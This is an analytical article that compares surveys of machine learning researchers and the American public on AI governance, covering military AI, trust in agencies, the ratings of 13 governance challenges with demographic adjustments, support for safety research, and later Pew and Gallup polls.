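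Everyone then responded to two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, Americans weakly agreed with both statements, one on investment and the other on cooperation. Their answers to the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. The article quoting Musk slightly reduced support for investment, and the other two articles had no clear effect.

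The public weakly supported military investment and researchers strongly opposed autonomous weapons, but the questions were too different to measure a disagreement. "AI military capabilities" could mean anything from supply software to weapons, and researchers' averages ranged from 0.46 to −1.30 across such uses. The public also answered with a rival in mind, while GovAI's questions to researchers mentioned no adversary. Even the control group had read about an arms race, so the experiment can't show what Americans would have thought without reading about one.

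The closest measure of public opinion on surveillance is a set of trust ratings for the agencies that might use it. The public rated its trust in the National Security Agency to develop AI at 1.28, and in the CIA and FBI at 1.21 each, slightly below the average for all 15 organizations. GovAI did not ask researchers to rate these agencies.

### Confidence in the military since 2018

Americans have less confidence in the military than they did when GovAI surveyed them. Gallup found that 74 percent had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in June 2018, compared with 61 percent in June 2026. Most of the drop came between 2020 and 2022, and the figure has stayed between 60 and 64 percent since then. The 2026 poll has a margin of error of 4 percentage points, so the 13-point fall is too large to be chance. YouGov (2025) also found in November 2025 that more than half of Americans had a great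 deal or quite a lot of confidence.

The military nevertheless remains one of the country's most trusted institutions. Of the 17 that Gallup asked about in 2026, only small business scored higher, at 67 percent, while large technology companies scored 20 percent. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that confidence in the military was 88 percent among Republicans and 42 percent among Democrats. Researchers might therefore differ much less from Democrats than from the public as a whole.

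Gallup's question doesn't mention AI, but it allows a rough estimate of how far the public's rating may have moved. If 13 percent of Americans lowered their rating of the military on AI by one point on GovAI's scale, the public's mean would fall by 0.13 and the gap would shrink from −0.83 to −0.70. If they lowered it by two points, the gap would be −0.57. To close the gap, the public's mean would have to fall to 0.73, lower than the 0.85 it gave Facebook on the develop question in 2018.

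This estimate assumes that researchers' trust in the military has not changed. The GovAI, CSET and RAND surveys can't test that assumption, because they took place between 2019 and 2021.

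## Which AI problems each group thinks matter most

Researchers and the public both thought it important to manage almost every AI problem on GovAI's list of 13. On 12 of the problems, their average ratings differed by only about 0.13 points, ignoring direction. The exception was competition between the United States and China, which researchers rated 1.77 and the public 2.52.

The table uses the means and standard errors published by Zhang and colleagues. A score of 2 means "somewhat important" and 3 means "very important".

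| Governance challenge | Researchers | Public | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China competition | 1.77 | 2.52 | −0.75 (−0.90 to −0.60) |
| Hiring bias | 2.18 | 2.54 | −0.36 (−0.49 to −0.23) |
| Technological unemployment | 2.27 | 2.50 | −0.23 (−0.36 to −0.10) |
| Value alignment | 2.35 | 2.55 | −0.20 (−0.33 to −0.07) |
| Cyber attacks | 2.40 | 2.59 | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.08) |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.58 | −0.11 (−0.23 to 0.01) |
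| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 | −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.04) |
| Disease diagnosis | 2.45 | 2.52 | −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.04) |
| Digital manipulation | 2.47 | 2.53 | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.05) |
| Surveillance | 2.53 | 2.56 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2.56 | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) |
| Criminal justice bias | 2.59 | 2.53 | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Critical AI systems failure | 2.57 | 2.47 | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.21) |

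"Value alignment" means making sure AI systems are safe, trustworthy and in line with human values. "Digital manipulation" is the use of AI to spread fake and harmful content online.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

Five gaps have intervals that exclude zero: US-China competition, hiring bias, technological unemployment, value alignment and cyber attacks. Researchers rated all five problems lower than the public did. All five gaps also pass the stricter test with a multiplier of 2.9, though value alignment passes by less than 0.01.

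Zhang and colleagues write that researchers placed slightly more importance than the public on critical system failures, criminal justice bias and autonomous vehicles. Researchers' average ratings were higher for all three, but the interval for each difference includes zero, so any of these differences could be due to random error.

They also describe "considerable overlap" between the groups, since both put data privacy, surveillance and the safety of autonomous vehicles among their top five challenges. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the public's 13 averages all lie within 0.15 points of each other, and a change of a few hundredths would reorder its list. The correlation between the two groups' averages is only about 0.1 when US-China competition is left out. Both groups thought the problems were important, but there is little evidence that they would rank them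 in the same order.

Respondents could call every challenge important without choosing between them, and between 53 and 64 percent of the public rated each one "very important". In another part of the public survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked people to judge 15 global risks. "Harmful consequences of AI" tied with synthetic biology as the least likely to occur within ten years, at 45 percent. Its expected impact was the second lowest, just above that of failing to address climate change. High ratings for managing AI therefore don't mean that Americans in 2018 considered it one of the world's most urgent problems.

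### What each group read

The one-line items for researchers and the paragraphs for the public sometimes described different problems. These are the largest mismatches:

| Challenge | Researchers' item | Public's item |
|---|---|---|
| US-China competition | "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" | "Prevent escalation of a U.S.-China AI arms race", with a warning about catastrophic accidents involving cyber and nuclear weapons |
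| Critical AI systems failure | Preventing failures such as a regional power outage lasting days or a trillion-dollar market crash | Preventing failures or accidents that some fear could kill a tenth of humanity or more |
| Autonomous weapons | Developing treaties to prevent their misuse | Banning their use, with a warning about mass violence |

The public rated critical failures 0.10 lower than researchers did, but the two groups were rating different events. The public read about a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, while researchers read about a power outage. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people gave lower ratings to dangers they considered unlikely. The public put the chance that critical failures would affect large numbers of Americans within ten years at 55 percent, compared with 69 percent for surveillance. Researchers may have rated critical failures higher because a power outage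 is easier to imagine.

Wording is a poor explanation for the gap on hiring bias. Both groups were asked about fairness and transparency in AI used for hiring and in AI used for criminal justice. The public read nearly identical paragraphs on the two subjects, and GovAI even left a reference to "hiring decisions" in the one about criminal justice. If reading a paragraph had raised the public's ratings, it should have raised both by a similar amount. But researchers rated hiring bias 0.36 points lower than the public did, and criminal justice bias 0.06 points higher.

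The public gave bias in hiring and bias in criminal justice almost the same score, while researchers rated bias in criminal justice 0.41 points higher than bias in hiring. GovAI didn't ask for reasons, but the researchers may have thought that an unfair prison sentence does more harm than an unfair rejection by an employer, or that courts are harder to avoid than any one company.

The items on cyber attacks, unemployment and value alignment also began with the same aims for both groups. The paragraphs shown to the public then added possible harms, such as attacks on hospital networks, robots doing most human jobs and AI systems physically hurting people. These details could have raised the public's ratings, but there is no way to tell from the surveys by how much.

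### The gap on US-China competition

The difference in wording matters most for US-China competition. The public answered a question about an arms race that might end in nuclear war, while researchers could easily have had ordinary competition between the two countries in mind. Someone could think ordinary competition harmless, or even good for research, and still want to prevent such an arms race.

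Zhang and colleagues offer a different caveat, that researchers may have believed the risks were real but doubted that careful management by "tech companies and governments" would reduce them. This could explain the low rating, but the public's question also covered management by these groups. The caveat would explain the gap only if researchers doubted such management more than the public did, which neither survey tested.

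Researchers' educational backgrounds explain only a little of their gap with the public. Those with first degrees from China rated the issue 2.26 on average, compared with 1.90 for those with American degrees and 1.59 for those with European degrees. Only 17 researchers with Chinese degrees rated it, so their difference from the American-educated group could be due to chance. The gap between the public and the 39 American-educated researchers alone is still −0.62, with an interval from −0.86 to −0.38.

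The groups' answers clearly differed on this challenge, by about twice as much as on any other. But this doesn't show that researchers worried less about an arms race, because they weren't asked about one.

### Country, age, training and sex

The other four clear gaps also remain among researchers with American first degrees, at −0.38 for unemployment, −0.36 for value alignment, −0.29 for hiring bias and −0.25 for cyber attacks. Each figure is based on fewer than 40 researchers, but all four intervals exclude zero. Foreign-educated researchers in the sample therefore don't explain why researchers rated these problems lower than the public did.

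Researchers' ratings of surveillance vary by country of education. Those with European first degrees rated it 2.81, and those with Chinese first degrees rated it 2.10. The researchers' overall average is close to the public's partly because these differences offset each other.

Age and technical training could explain much of the gap between researchers' and the public's ratings. Zhang and Dafoe found that 85 percent of Americans older than 73 considered each AI governance challenge very important, compared with 40 percent of those younger than 38. People with degrees in computer science or engineering rated all the challenges as less important than other people did. Machine learning researchers are mostly young and technically trained, so they might give lower ratings than the public even if doing AI research had no effect on their opinions.

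Zhang and Dafoe's regression allows a rough estimate for hiring bias. Their model lets the effect of each trait vary from one challenge to another, and the effects they publish are those for hiring bias. Suppose that everyone in the public sample were under 38 and had a four-year degree in computer science or engineering, and that nine-tenths were men:

- **Technical degree:** About 10 percent of the sample had one, and having one lowered the rating by 0.35. Raising the share to 100 percent would lower the average by about 0.32.
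- **Age:** Compared with people under 38, ratings were 0.11 higher at ages 38 to 53, 0.35 higher at 54 to 72 and 0.44 higher from 73. Making everyone under 38 would lower the average by about 0.17.
- **Four-year degree:** College graduates gave ratings 0.15 higher than people who had not gone beyond high school. Making everyone a graduate would raise the average by about 0.09.
- **Sex:** Men's ratings were 0.02 higher than women's, so adding men would raise the average by about 0.01.

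Together these changes would lower the public's rating by about 0.39, from 2.54 to 2.15, close to the researchers' 2.18. Differences in the groups' makeup could therefore explain the whole gap on hiring bias, but the estimate is rough. Random error in the effect of a technical degree alone could move it by nearly 0.2 points in either direction. It is also rough because some researchers are over 38 or studied mathematics or physics.

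If age and training lowered ratings of the other challenges by similar amounts, researchers would be more concerned than comparable Americans about most of them. On criminal justice bias, for example, researchers already score slightly above the public as a whole. Zhang and Dafoe don't publish the separate effects for the other 12 challenges, so this is only a possibility.

The 0.28-point difference between male researchers and others implies that the shortage of women lowers researchers' ratings by a little over 0.1 points, but the public's ratings of hiring bias imply that sex has almost no effect.

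A proper adjustment would compare researchers with members of the public of the same age, sex and training on each challenge. That requires individual answers from both surveys, and GovAI hasn't released the researchers' answers. The published breakdowns show one trait at a time, so nobody outside the project can pick out a group such as American-educated women in their thirties. The public survey also included only 195 people with computer science or engineering degrees, and since each person rated five of the 13 challenges, only about 75 of them rated any given one.

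The unadjusted figures show how the two groups' opinions actually differ, which is what a policymaker consulting both would want to know. Adjustment helps to show whether working on machine learning changes people's opinions, but even for that purpose, removing the effect of a technical degree would remove part of what makes someone a machine learning researcher.

### Researchers' support for more safety research

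Although researchers rated value alignment below most other challenges, 68 percent of them told GovAI in 2019 that AI safety research should have a higher priority than it had at the time. These results are compatible because the first question was about careful management by companies and governments, while the second was about the priority of research relative to the present. Someone could want more safety research and still consider other problems more pressing for governments.

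In a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers by Grace and colleagues, 49 percent wanted safety to be a higher priority. Zhang and colleagues report that support has grown significantly since then, but warn that a change in the definition of safety may have caused the increase.

The 2016 survey defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than making AI more capable. Its examples included policy research and work on long-term threats to human existence. In 2019 GovAI described it as work that makes AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends. Its examples were making algorithms interpretable, helping systems cope with unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs, and matching systems' behavior to the operator's intentions.

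Many researchers would want to solve the problems on the 2019 list just to make their systems work well, while supporting the 2016 version meant favoring work intended mainly to reduce risk. The 19-point rise could therefore reflect a change in opinion, the more appealing description, or both, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

Fifty-nine percent of the researchers also agreed that research institutions should practice "pre-publication review", a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing work that might do harm. Support was higher among researchers who knew more about AI safety or wanted it to have a higher priority. GovAI didn't ask the public about pre-publication review or how much priority AI safety should have.

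### Optimism, worries and regulation since 2019

In 2024, 56 percent of experts and 17 percent of US adults surveyed by Pew Research Center expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 47 percent were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11 percent of adults.

The large share of men among the experts explains little of this difference. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected a positive effect, compared with 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women in the public. If half the experts had been women, about 50 percent of experts would have expected a positive effect, and the gap would have shrunk from 39 percentage points to about 33.

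On specific worries, the two groups were sometimes much closer:

| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

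The difference over jobs is in the same direction as in GovAI's surveys, where researchers gave technological unemployment a lower rating than the public did. Many experts still thought AI could do people's work. Sixty-two percent expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public. McClain and colleagues also report that 51 percent of experts, but only 19 percent of the public, thought AI would drive people around better than a human would. Experts may have expected new jobs to replace many of those lost, but these figures don't test that.

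Differences between the surveys may explain why Pew found equal concern about bias, while in 2019 researchers gave hiring bias a much lower rating than the public did. Pew asked about biased decisions in general, which includes criminal justice, where GovAI found no clear gap. Pew also recruited some experts through conferences on ethics and fairness, whose speakers may worry about bias more than most machine learning researchers do.

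McClain and colleagues found that female experts worried far more than male experts about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information, while most differences between men and women in the public were minimal. GovAI also found a clear difference by sex among researchers and almost none in the public's ratings of hiring bias.

Although the experts were optimistic about AI, they were nearly as worried as the public about weak regulation. Fifty-six percent of experts and about six in ten adults were more concerned that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. Among the public, 64 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans shared this concern. Fifty-seven percent of experts and 55 percent of adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

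The public supported oversight before the recent AI boom. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe found that 82 percent of Americans agreed that AI, robots or both should be carefully managed, and only 6 percent disagreed. They didn't mention any downsides or a regulator in the question, so it was easier to agree with than a particular law.

Polls from 2026 suggest that the public's worries have persisted. RealClearPolling's review found that Americans saw more risk than reward in AI, and Navigator Research found in October that most wanted more regulation. These polls didn't cover AI experts, so they don't show whether experts still share the public's concern about weak rules.
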